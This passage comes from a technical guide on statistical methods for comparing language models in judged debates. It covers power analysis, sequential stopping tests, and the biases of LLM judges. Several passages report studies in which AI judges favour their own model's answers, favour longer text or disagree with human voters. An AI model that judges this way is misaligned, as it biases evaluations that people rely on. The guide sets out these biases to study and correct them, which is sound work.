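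Which source of variation is larger depends on the settings. On another programming test, variation between answers dominated when the models' word choice was fairly random (a temperature of 0.8), and variation between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2. Debates may differ from these tests because each model also responds to its opponent's speeches. Wang's results are therefore a reason to measure the components of variation in a pilot rather than assume they will be the same in debates.

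In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), each model answered the questions three times, and a panel of judges graded each set of answers three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much across new answers as across repeated gradings of the same answers, so the money was better spent on collecting more answers than on grading the same ones again.

Repeated judging can still be worthwhile when a judgment is much cheaper than a debate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates from more than 10,000 judgments that a comparison on 100 questions has about 14 wrong outcomes if the judge decides each question once, and about 5 if it decides each 11 times and the majority verdict counts. If these errors were random, an error rate of 14% would shrink a true lead to 72% of its size, and a rate of 5% would shrink it to 90%. Using eleven judgments per debate would then reduce the number of debates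 needed by 36%, but multiply the total number of judgments by seven. But the errors are probably concentrated in close debates, where a wrong verdict matters less.

### Different judges

One judge may consistently prefer A's style and another B's, and adding motions or repeated readings by the same judge won't average that preference out. The preference is part of the result if the claim is about how well A persuades that particular judge. If the claim is about judges in general, it counts as error and adds a fourth term to the variance, σ_J² divided by the number of judges, which doesn't shrink as N grows.

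*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how far apart two systems' win rates against a baseline must be to be distinguishable. Four judges compared the replies of 12 AI systems with those of a fixed baseline model, in both reading orders. With one judge and 30 questions, the win rates had to differ by 19.1 percentage points. The required difference fell to 10.1 points with 500 questions and 9.8 with 805, so the 305 additional questions lowered it by only 0.3 points. Adding a second judge at 500 questions lowered it to 7.5 points.

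These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so a test would miss a true difference of exactly that size half the time. Reaching 80% power adds another 0.84 standard errors, which makes the thresholds 43% higher. The published numbers also imply that, with one judge and more than about 100 questions, disagreement between judges is the largest source of error.

Applied to debates, the same variance between judges (0.0011, or a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points) would have a large effect. With a single judge, no number of motions could reliably establish a 50-point gap for judges in general, because the minimum detectable difference never falls below 9.3 percentage points, or 65 Elo points. With the other variances as before and every judge reading every debate, the requirements would be:

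| Judges | Motions for a 50-point gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | about 1,070 |
| 3 | about 360 |
| 5 | about 225 |

The figures for two and three judges are optimistic, because so few judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ. Anand's estimate comes from a small experiment with single replies, and judges could disagree more or less about debates. The overall pattern is more dependable than the exact numbers. The first few additional judges reduce the number of motions needed by hundreds, and later ones reduce it only slightly. Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share, and neither does adding motions.

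### Estimating power by simulation

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that varies the same things as the real study. The organiser estimates the variance from each source, then projects the error for other combinations of questions, prompts and repeats.

For debates, a pilot could have two swapped pairs on each of 20 or more motions, with two readings of every debate. Each reading of a pair gives one pair score, so every motion has four. The components follow in three steps:

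1. Calculate the variance between the two readings of the same pair, and average it over all pairs. This estimates σ_E².
2. Average the two readings of each pair, and calculate the variance between the two pairs on the same motion. This estimates σ_G² + σ_E²/2, so subtract half the result of step 1.
3. Average all four scores of each motion, and calculate the variance between motions. This estimates σ_M² + σ_G²/2 + σ_E²/4, so subtract the last two parts.

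If a subtraction gives a negative number, the organiser should use zero. Looking only at how much the overall average moves across several runs of the whole pilot wastes information. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five averages was about 500 times as variable as one based on the results within each question.

The variance formula is enough for large samples, but a simulation is safer for small samples, lopsided motions or unusual schedules. The program below simulates thousands of experiments with a known true gap, applies the planned test to each and counts how often the result is significant.

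```
inputs:
  pilot_g     side advantage of each pilot motion, in log-odds
  gap         Elo gap to detect
  spread      how much the gap varies between motions, in log-odds
  N, R, J     motions, swapped pairs per motion, judgments per debate
  f           chance that a judgment names the wrong winner

significant = 0
repeat 5000 times:
  for each of N motions:
    g = random choice from pilot_g
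    d = random normal(mean = gap / 173.7, sd = spread)
    wins = 0
    repeat R times:
      for side in (+1, -1):              # A argues PRO, then CON
        p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(d + side * g)))
        winner = A with probability p, otherwise B
        repeat J times:
          verdict = winner, but the other model with probability f
          if verdict is A: wins = wins + 1
    lead[motion] = wins / (2 * R * J) - 0.5
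  if sign_flip_p_value(lead) <= 0.05: significant = significant + 1

power = significant / 5000
```

The organiser can estimate the side advantages from debates between two copies of one model. If PRO wins w of n such debates on a motion, a reasonable estimate of g is the natural logarithm of (w + ½)/(n − w + ½). Adding the halves keeps the estimate finite when one side wins every debate. With only a few pilot debates per motion, luck makes some motions look more lopsided than they are, so the simulation will tend to overestimate how many debates are needed. To find f, the organiser can have the judge read the same debates twice. If its two verdicts differ in a share u of the debates, f is the smaller solution of u = 2f(1 − f). For example, if the verdicts differ in 9.5% of the debates, f is 5%.

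Two checks help catch programming errors. With a gap of zero, no more than about 5% of the experiments should be significant. With a 50-point gap, one pair and one judgment per motion, and g, spread and f all zero, the power should reach 80% near 205 motions, as in the exact column of the first table. With 5,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to about one percentage point. The organiser then raises N until the power is high enough, and repeats the calculation with a larger side advantage and a larger spread to see how much the required N depends on the pilot.

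### What two published samples could detect

In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built Agent4Debate, a system of four cooperating agents that search for material, analyse it, write the speeches and review them. They used 200 debates on 66 Chinese motions to rate seven versions of it, two simpler systems and a group of human debaters. From the results, they estimated that a new system reaches "a relatively stable ranking after about 15 debates".

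Fifteen debates can identify only very large differences. A new system that meets opponents of average strength in 15 separate debates must win at least 12 for a significant result. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it needs a true win rate of about 84%, or a lead of 290 Elo points. The whole field in the study spans only 80 points on the automatic judge's scale. If those are standard Elo points, a system 80 points ahead of its opponents would show a significant lead after 15 debates only 11% of the time.

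But the ratings may understate the real differences. In a separate test of 20 debates, Agent4Debate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.62 out of 3 against the simpler system with the same model. That is 87%, which corresponds to a gap of about 335 Elo points, yet their ratings differ by only 50. Fifteen debates would be enough to detect an 87% win rate with 89% power.

Fifteen debates may be enough to tell a weak system from a strong one, but not to put similar systems in order. The study's 95% intervals support this. The interval for the top system runs from 18 points below its rating to 69 above, while all seven versions of Agent4Debate have ratings within 30 points of one another.

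The second example is *This House Debates AI*, in which Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of the time in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate, so 51.2% is consistent with 256 of 500 verdicts, though it is impossible with 100 whole wins and losses. How much information the 500 verdicts provide depends on how often the five raters agree, so the design effect from the discussion of topics applies here too, with m = 5.

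| Verdicts on the same debate | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% interval for the win rate | Detectable win rate (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always agree | 100 | 41% to 61% | 64% (100 Elo points) |
| have a correlation of 0.3 | 227 | 45% to 58% | 59% (65 Elo points) |
| are independent | 500 | 47% to 56% | 56% (44 Elo points) |

Even under the most favourable assumption, either side could have a modest advantage. The humans also differed in ability and averaged about five debates each, so the uncertainty is greater if the comparison is meant to apply to experienced debaters in general. The result supports calling the model competitive with these opponents, but not claiming that the model and the humans were equal to within a few percentage points.

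### Reporting a result that isn't significant

Suppose two organisers compare the same two models and both report "no significant difference, p = 0.4", but one used 25 balanced motions and the other used 1,000. The first could reliably detect only gaps of about 145 Elo points or more, so its result doesn't rule out most differences of interest. The second would probably have detected a gap of 22 points. A reader can tell the two results apart only if the reports also give the minimum detectable difference.

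*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic's objections help a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer is correct. For two of five pairs of models, debate made no significant difference to the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated changes were +0.014 and −0.002, and the minimum detectable differences were about 0.033 and 0.046. The paper therefore concludes that debate did not improve the score by more than roughly 0.03 to 0.05, and explicitly does not conclude that debate had no effect.

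The minimum detectable difference is easy to calculate because it is 2.80 times the standard error, which the test has already produced. For the first pair, the standard error was about 0.012. The confidence interval also belongs in the report. It shows which differences remain plausible after the experiment, while the minimum detectable difference shows how small a difference the experiment could detect. For the same pair, the interval ran from −0.009 to +0.037.

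The organiser should not calculate power from the observed lead. As Kotawala notes, for a single comparison this only restates the p-value. A result with p just under 0.05 will always appear to come from a sample about half the size needed for 80% power, because the observed lead is 1.96 standard errors and the formula requires 2.80. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, a difference of 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions was barely significant (p = 0.049), and reliably detecting a difference that small would take 20,255 questions.

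With 25 motions, the match between GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b could reliably detect only a gap of more than 300 Elo points, if equally strong models would also sweep only 12% of the pairs on these motions.

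## Stopping early without raising the error rate

Suppose an organiser has planned for 152 sweeps, and A leads 28–10 after 38. Under some stopping rules, the organiser can declare A better now and save the cost of the remaining debates, but only if they chose the rule before the first debate.

### Why repeated checking produces false positives

An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the organiser runs it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Suppose two models are equally strong, so each sweep is equally likely to go to either one, and the organiser runs the exact sign test after every ten sweeps and stops at the first significant result.

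| Sweeps so far | Narrowest significant lead | False positives if this is the only check | False positives at this check or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 21–9 | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 27–13 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 33–17 | 3.3% | 10.1% |

No check has an error rate above 4.3%, but the organiser wrongly declares a winner in 10.1% of comparisons. This is because the organiser stops as soon as a result is significant and otherwise runs ten more sweeps, which adds another chance of a false positive. With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive is eventually certain.

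*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation that also used five checks, but spread them over more tosses. Each experiment applied an approximate test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses of a fair coin, and 16.5% of the 10,000 experiments wrongly showed a bias.

The simplest method is to set the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% error rate equally among them, so that five checks each use a 1% level. This keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their data. A test designed for continuous checking is more efficient.

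### Wald's test on sweeps

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. Here they are that A wins 50% of the sweeps and that A wins 60%. The test keeps a running total, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of

(probability of the results if A's share is 60%) / (probability if it is 50%).

An A sweep adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the total, and a B sweep adds ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. A split adds nothing.

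A test with a one-sided false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80% should end in A's favour 80% of the time if the share is 60%, and 5% of the time if it is 50%. The upper bound is therefore ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and the lower bound is ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. The organiser keeps running debates while the total is between these bounds.

Here is a short invented match:

| Motion | Result | Running total |
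|---|---|---|
| 1 | split | 0 |
| 2 | B sweeps | −0.22 |
| 3 | B sweeps | −0.45 |
| 4 | A sweeps | −0.26 |
| 5 | B sweeps | −0.49 |
| 6 | split | −0.49 |
| 7 | B sweeps | −0.71 |
| 8 | B sweeps | −0.93 |
| 9 | B sweeps | −1.16 |
| 10 | split | −1.16 |
| 11 | B sweeps | −1.38 |
| 12 | B sweeps | −1.60, stop |

The organiser concludes that the results don't support a 60% share for A. Although B leads 8–1, the results don't establish that B is better. To test that, the organiser needs to run a second test alongside the first, with the models exchanged and a 2.5% error rate for each test. The upper bound then rises to 3.47, and B's total in this match would be only 1.24.

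Reaching the upper bound takes longer, because A needs 16 sweeps in a row or a score such as 28–10 or 40–20. The organiser at the start of this section could therefore stop at 28–10 if they had planned to use this test.

The expected number of sweeps is the average final total divided by the average change per sweep. If A's true share is 60%, the average final total is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91 and the average change is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201, which gives about 95 sweeps. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 152. If 40% of pairs are decisive, stopping early takes roughly 285 fewer debates than the fixed sample's 760. The true average is a few sweeps higher, because the formula ignores that the total usually lands slightly beyond a bound.

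When the models are equal, the test takes about 66 sweeps on average. It takes longest when the true share lies between the hypotheses. At a true share of 55%, the average is about 106 sweeps, and roughly a quarter of tests run past 152. An organiser with a limited budget can set a maximum beforehand and report the result as undecided if the test reaches it.

### Stockfish's generalised test and normalised Elo

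When a pair has four verdicts, or when chess games can end in draws, the pair score has five possible values, and an average of 52% for A doesn't determine how often each occurs. Chess software used to handle this by estimating a draw parameter, converting the Elo bounds to another scale and running Wald's test on that scale. Michel had partly suggested this procedure, but in *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever* called it "ridiculously circuitous" and proposed testing the expected score directly, treating the draw rate as unknown.

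Stockfish's testing system does this with a generalised SPRT on colour-reversed pairs. For each hypothesis, it finds the probabilities of the five scores that fit the results best while having the required average. It then compares the two likelihoods as in Wald's test. For small differences, the total is approximately

N × (s₁ − s₀) × (2s̄ − s₀ − s₁) / (2σ²),

where N is the number of pairs, s̄ the observed average pair score, s₀ and s₁ the averages under the two hypotheses, and σ² the variance of the pair scores. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the permitted error rates shrink. With only a few pairs, the estimated variance can be far too low or even zero, so a debate organiser should set a minimum number of pairs and check the error rate by simulation.

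The formula also explains why Stockfish's developers set their bounds in normalised Elo. This scale divides the lead by its standard deviation, t = (s − ½)/σ, and multiplies the result by a constant to give numbers of a familiar size. In terms of t, the total becomes

N × (t₁ − t₀) × (2t − t₀ − t₁) / 2.

The variance no longer appears, so the expected length depends on the bounds and the true value of t, but not separately on the draw rate or the openings. If the bounds were in ordinary Elo, the expected number of games would change with each new set of openings.

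For debates, suppose we test a lead of 0.2 standard deviations per pair against no lead. With the error rates above, detecting a true lead of that size takes about 95 motions, whether the motions are balanced or lopsided. But that lead corresponds to about 50 Elo points on balanced motions and about 61 on motions that the easier side wins 80% of the time. An organiser who wants to detect a particular Elo gap therefore needs to convert it to standard deviations, using σ estimated from a pilot.

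Narrow bounds require more games, because the length of the test grows with the inverse square of the distance between the bounds. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists bounds of 0 and 2 for Stockfish's tests with short games, and 0 and 10 for weak engines. The narrower pair needs about 25 times as many games. Normalised Elo is less suitable for rankings. In *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, Laskos pointed out that a rating scale also needs differences to add up across several engines, and questioned whether normalised Elo differences do.

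A guide for chess programmers, also titled *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives the results of a completed test that compared Elo differences of 0 and 5. In 2,093 pairs of games, the new version of an engine scored 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points in 130, 455, 782, 570 and 156 pairs respectively, an average of 52%. The log-likelihood ratio reached 2.90, just above the upper stopping bound of 2.89. The approximate formula gives 2.9 if the differences are in normalised Elo but 3.8 if they are in ordinary Elo, so a report must name the scale.

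### Tests that allow stopping at any moment

Wald's upper bound assumes that the test also stops at the lower bound. If an organiser ignores the lower bound and keeps going, the false-positive rate can rise from 5% to as much as 6.25% (1/16). Raising the upper bound to ln(20) = 3.00 removes the need for a lower bound. The organiser can then stop for any reason, including running out of budget, and the chance of ever wrongly declaring A better stays at or below 5%.

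Such a test uses an e-process, which *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) defines as a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every possible stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level. By Ville's inequality, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α.

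Betting gives the simplest construction. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, used it for AI agents that edit their own instructions and must decide whether each edit is an improvement. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and ties don't count. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth E on the new version each time:

E becomes E × (1 + λ) after a win and E × (1 − λ) after a loss.

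In debates, sweeps count as the wins and losses. If A is no better than B, a bet on A is at best fair, so wealth rarely reaches 20. This assumes only that a sweep for A is never more likely than one for B, whatever the earlier results. With λ = 0.2, a sweep for A multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a sweep for B multiplies it by 0.8, the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test of 50% against 60%.

If the bet is too large, the wealth can tend toward zero even when the bet is on the better model. ZayxShawn used λ = 0.5, which can end a test after eight straight wins. But if A's true share of sweeps is 60%, the logarithm of the wealth changes by 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.5) = −0.034 per sweep on average. With this bet, the wealth tends to grow only if A wins more than about 63% of the sweeps, a gap of 47 Elo points.

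The method worked for ZayxShawn's agents, which were looking for larger improvements. When no large improvement was available, agents that kept every edit with a higher score on 40 problems adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. A later check on new problems found that 72% to 100% of those edits had no benefit. Agents that used the betting test adopted almost no edits. But the 5% guarantee covers each edit separately, so a long run can still contain false positives. The same applies to an organiser who compares many pairs of models.

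Kotawala averaged the likelihood ratios for shares from 1% to 99% instead of choosing one bet. In simulations of paired results, false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%. On average, the test needed 1.84 to 2.32 times as many observations as a fixed sample with 80% power. At that rate, detecting a 60% share would take about 360 to 450 sweeps, instead of the 194 needed for a two-sided test with a fixed sample.

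The comparison overstates the extra observations needed for early stopping, because Kotawala's test eventually found the difference in 97% to 100% of the simulations, and a fixed sample with 98% power would also need about twice as many observations as one with 80% power. The loss of power is easier to see with a fixed budget. If A's share is 60% and the budget allows 152 sweeps, the betting test with λ = 0.2 has about 63% power, compared with 80% for one test at the end.

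A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, and in 95% of experiments all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct a confidence sequence by testing every candidate value with an e-process and keeping the values whose process has not reached 20. After a score of 62–38, the ordinary interval for A's share of sweeps runs from 52% to 72%, while the interval from a confidence sequence that gives all shares equal weight runs from 46% to 76%.

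### Which data the methods assume

These methods allow an evaluation to stop at any time, but they don't work on every kind of data. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) applies an e-process to paired scores from paid model services, where evaluations often end because the budget runs out. Pairs from the same episode depend on one another even after shuffling, so the method scores each episode as a block. Similarly, debates on ten motions about the same tax proposal may have to count as one observation.

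When the list of motions is fixed, their order can also produce a false result. Suppose A is better on half of the motions and B on the other half, so that they are equal on average. If A's good motions come first, a test that checks after every motion can declare A better. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulations that methods designed for a stream of independent, similar questions produce too many false results here. The paper's method checks only after a complete run through the list. The organiser must define blocks within each run beforehand, and the method assumes that both the runs and the blocks within them are independent. Its conclusions apply only to the questions on the list.

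When to check the results therefore depends on the claim. If an organiser draws each motion at random from a large pool and wants to compare the models on that pool, they can check after every swapped pair. If the claim is about 25 particular motions, they should check only after completing a new swapped pair on each of the 25.

Random selection is also not much worse than more complex schemes. Hsu and Shekhar, who assume independent answers to a fixed set of questions, tested rules that pick the most informative question next. On some datasets, choosing uniformly at random worked better.

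### Running the test and reporting the result

Before the first debate, the organiser should write down the hypotheses, the error rates, the bounds, the maximum number of motions and how often to check the results. If the organiser widens the gap between the hypotheses midway because the test is taking too long, the problem of repeated checking returns. Putting the motions in random order prevents a topic that is easy for one model from dominating the early debates.

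Each check should use only complete swapped pairs. Stopping after the first debate of a pair gives one model an extra turn on PRO, and an organiser who stops whenever A is ahead will tend to stop when A has just had the easier side. If several debates run at once, those in progress when the total crosses a bound should finish and count towards the published estimate, but they don't change the decision.

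That estimate will usually exaggerate the difference if the test stopped early in A's favour. Suppose A's true share of sweeps is 60%, or 35 Elo points. These are some of the scores at which Wald's test can stop:

| Final score | A's share of sweeps | Elo gap it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 16–0 | 100% | infinite |
| 28–10 | 74% | 89 |
| 40–20 | 67% | 60 |
| 62–38 | 62% | 43 |

If the test stops in A's favour before the 140th sweep, A's share is always above 60%, because only a larger lead can reach the bound that early. For this reason, the chess guide warns readers not to trust the Elo estimate in its example. Stockfish's system uses a separate formula for completed tests, which treats the running total as a random walk between the bounds. A debate organiser can instead run a fixed number of new motions after the test and estimate the gap from those alone.

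An organiser who cares more about the size of the difference than about declaring a winner can stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when an interval is narrower than a chosen width. It assumes that the questions come in random order and that observations within a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In nine settings, the method would have cut the planned trials by 57% to 97%, while changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plan was large, with about 200 questions asked ten times each, so a smaller plan would leave fewer trials to cut. Because the method controls precision rather than the false-positive rate, an organiser who wants to declare a winner still needs one of the sequential tests.

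## Errors that swapping does not remove

A significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation for A's lead, but A may still lead only because the judge likes the way it writes. Swapping sides and orders cancels any advantage from a side or position, because each model has it equally often. It does not cancel an advantage specific to one model, such as a writing style the judge prefers, because the model keeps that advantage in every debate.

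| What the judge favours | What has the advantage | After a full exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The popular answer to the motion | a side | cancels |
| The last speech, or the first text on the page | a position | cancels |
| The name "Red" | a name | cancels if the models also exchange names |
| Long speeches, headings or a confident tone | the model that writes that way | remains |
| Text that resembles the judge's own | models related to the judge | remains |

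### A judge with a constant bonus

Let d again be A's lead in strength and g the side advantage, both in log-odds, and suppose the judge gives A a bonus b in every debate. A's log-odds of winning are then d + b + g on the easier side and d + b − g on the harder side, so

odds of an A sweep against a B sweep = e^(2(d + b)).

Swapping sides still cancels the side advantage, but not the bonus b. Since b appears only in the sum d + b, this judge's verdicts cannot show how much of A's lead comes from strength and how much from the bonus.

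Suppose the two models are equally strong, the motions are balanced and the bonus is worth 50 Elo points. A's expected win rate is 57%, and the approximate results are:

| Motions, each debated twice | Typical 95% interval for A's win rate | Chance of wrongly declaring A better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% to 67% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% to 64% | 53% |
| 200 | 52% to 62% | 82% |
| 400 | 54% to 61% | 98% |

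Running more debates makes the wrong answer look more certain. The bonus can even make the weaker model appear stronger. If B is really 30 points stronger, a 50-point bonus makes A appear 20 points ahead, and about 1,190 motions give an 80% chance of a significant result in A's favour.

As with any judge's preference, the bonus is an error only if the claim goes beyond this particular judge.

### Judges that are consistent but disagree with people

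*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether judges that give the same verdict in both orders also agree with people. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of replies, seeing each pair in both orders. Chatbot Arena users had already voted on these pairs. The replies came from nine AI systems, which form 36 possible pairings.

The rank correlation in the table, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last column covers 23 pairs in which one system won at least 60% of the human votes. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair. They counted a judge as settled on a pair if, for at least one sample size, 95% or more of the samples favoured the same system as the human votes.

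| Judge | Same result in both orders | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs ranked the opposite way (of 36) | Pairs never settled (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Opus was the most consistent judge, but it was further from the human ranking than two cheaper models, Haiku and Flash-Lite. Those two needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the human choice in 22 of the 23 pairs. In the pairs where the other judges never settled on the human choice, their verdicts gave it a win rate close to 50% or favoured the other system, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge is unlikely to help.

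These were chat replies rather than debates, and users voted for the replies they liked, which may not have been the correct ones. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. With only nine systems, random errors could have produced any of the five rank correlations. The judges' treatment of particular companies' systems, discussed below, is better evidence of systematic bias.

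*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* compares judges on actual exam-question debates. Four models debated 50 questions in seven tournaments, each with a different judge. Each tournament had 600 debates, and every model argued each side 150 times. The table gives each debater's win rate.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 63.7% | 42.0% | 22.7% |
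| GPT-4o mini | 77.7% | 64.0% | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 31.0% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67.3% | 63.3% | 42.3% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the questions | 56.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% |

Six judges produced the same ranking, though the two versions of Llama separated the models much less. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, didn't separate them at all. It repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the program then awarded the debate to PRO. When sides are swapped, a judge that always chooses PRO gives every model a win rate of exactly 50%. Swapping had removed the bias towards PRO, but the win rates contained no information about the models, and a reader could have mistaken them for evidence that all four were equally good.

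Four of the judges were also debaters, and none clearly favoured itself. Mistral Large, for instance, gave itself a win rate of 69.7%, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mixtral gave it win rates ranging from 67.3% to 77.7%. But chance alone moves such a win rate by about three percentage points, so this comparison could miss a moderate self-preference.

### Judges that favour their own model's text

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed the bias,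 which ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A win rate alone would have been a misleading measure of a judge's bias toward its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and it placed its own answer only 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, yet it still placed that answer 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

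Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges therefore probably respond to something in the text, such as its style. They also ranked an answer twice as long 1.31 places better on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another possible explanation for why a judge chooses its own answer. A model that gets a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it is also bad at judging answers to that question. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained significant.

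In one test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions 33.5% of the time. But it chose other models' wrong answers more often, so the test gave no evidence that it favoured itself. Gemma 2 9B did favour itself in a test of general helpfulness, where it chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than comparable answers from other models.

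The size of the bias also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no bias when four models revised text to meet instructions that a program could check. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Debates on disputed motions have no standard that a program could check, so a judge's taste can have more influence, but these experiments don't show how large the bias would be in a debate.

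Using a stronger judge does not reliably reduce its bias towards its own outputs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased. A structured evaluation method reduced the bias by only 31.5% on average.

The usual precaution is to use a judge from a company that made neither debater. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the judge may still be biased towards one of them. In Han and Kim's data, Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's 25 percentage points higher than the human voters did. Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower than the voters did.

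An organiser can look for such preferences by having several judges read the same transcripts. If A scores 62% with one judge and 50% with another, and the gap is too large to be chance, at least one judge has a preference that the other doesn't share. The comparison doesn't show which judge is closer to human judgement. The organiser can deal with length directly by setting a word limit, enforcing it with a program and recording the length of every speech.

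### What a panel can repair

Averaging over several judges works if their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they overlap by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges provide as much information as

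k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five would be worth 1.95, and even an unlimited number only about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests and a test of preferences between replies, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different families.

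In Han and Kim's figures, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 25 percentage points too high, but the average over all five judges was only 4 points too high because Haiku and Flash-Lite erred in the other direction. All five judges scored systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than people did, so the average for each company is still 12 points too low, and adding judges with the same bias wouldn't change that.

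Requiring two judges to agree can at least expose an unreliable one. In 23 comparisons with a significant human winner, Luna reached a significant conclusion in 14 and was right in 7. When Haiku also had to agree, 8 conclusions remained and 7 were right, but 15 comparisons were left undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the human votes in 22 of the 23 but were wrong about the same one, so requiring both to agree added nothing to what either showed alone. Without human votes, an organiser couldn't have distinguished this case from the first.

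### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people judge a sample of the debates, the organiser can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing for this purpose. For debates, let p be the share of verdicts that the judge gives to A. Let q_A be the share of A's human-judged wins that the judge also gives to A, and q_B the corresponding share for B. The corrected win rate is

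(p + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1).

Suppose the judge gives A 57% of 400 debates. People judge 200 of them, in complete swapped pairs, and give 100 to each model. The judge agrees on 85 of A's wins but only 71 of B's. The corrected win rate is

(0.57 + 0.71 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.28/0.56 = 50%.

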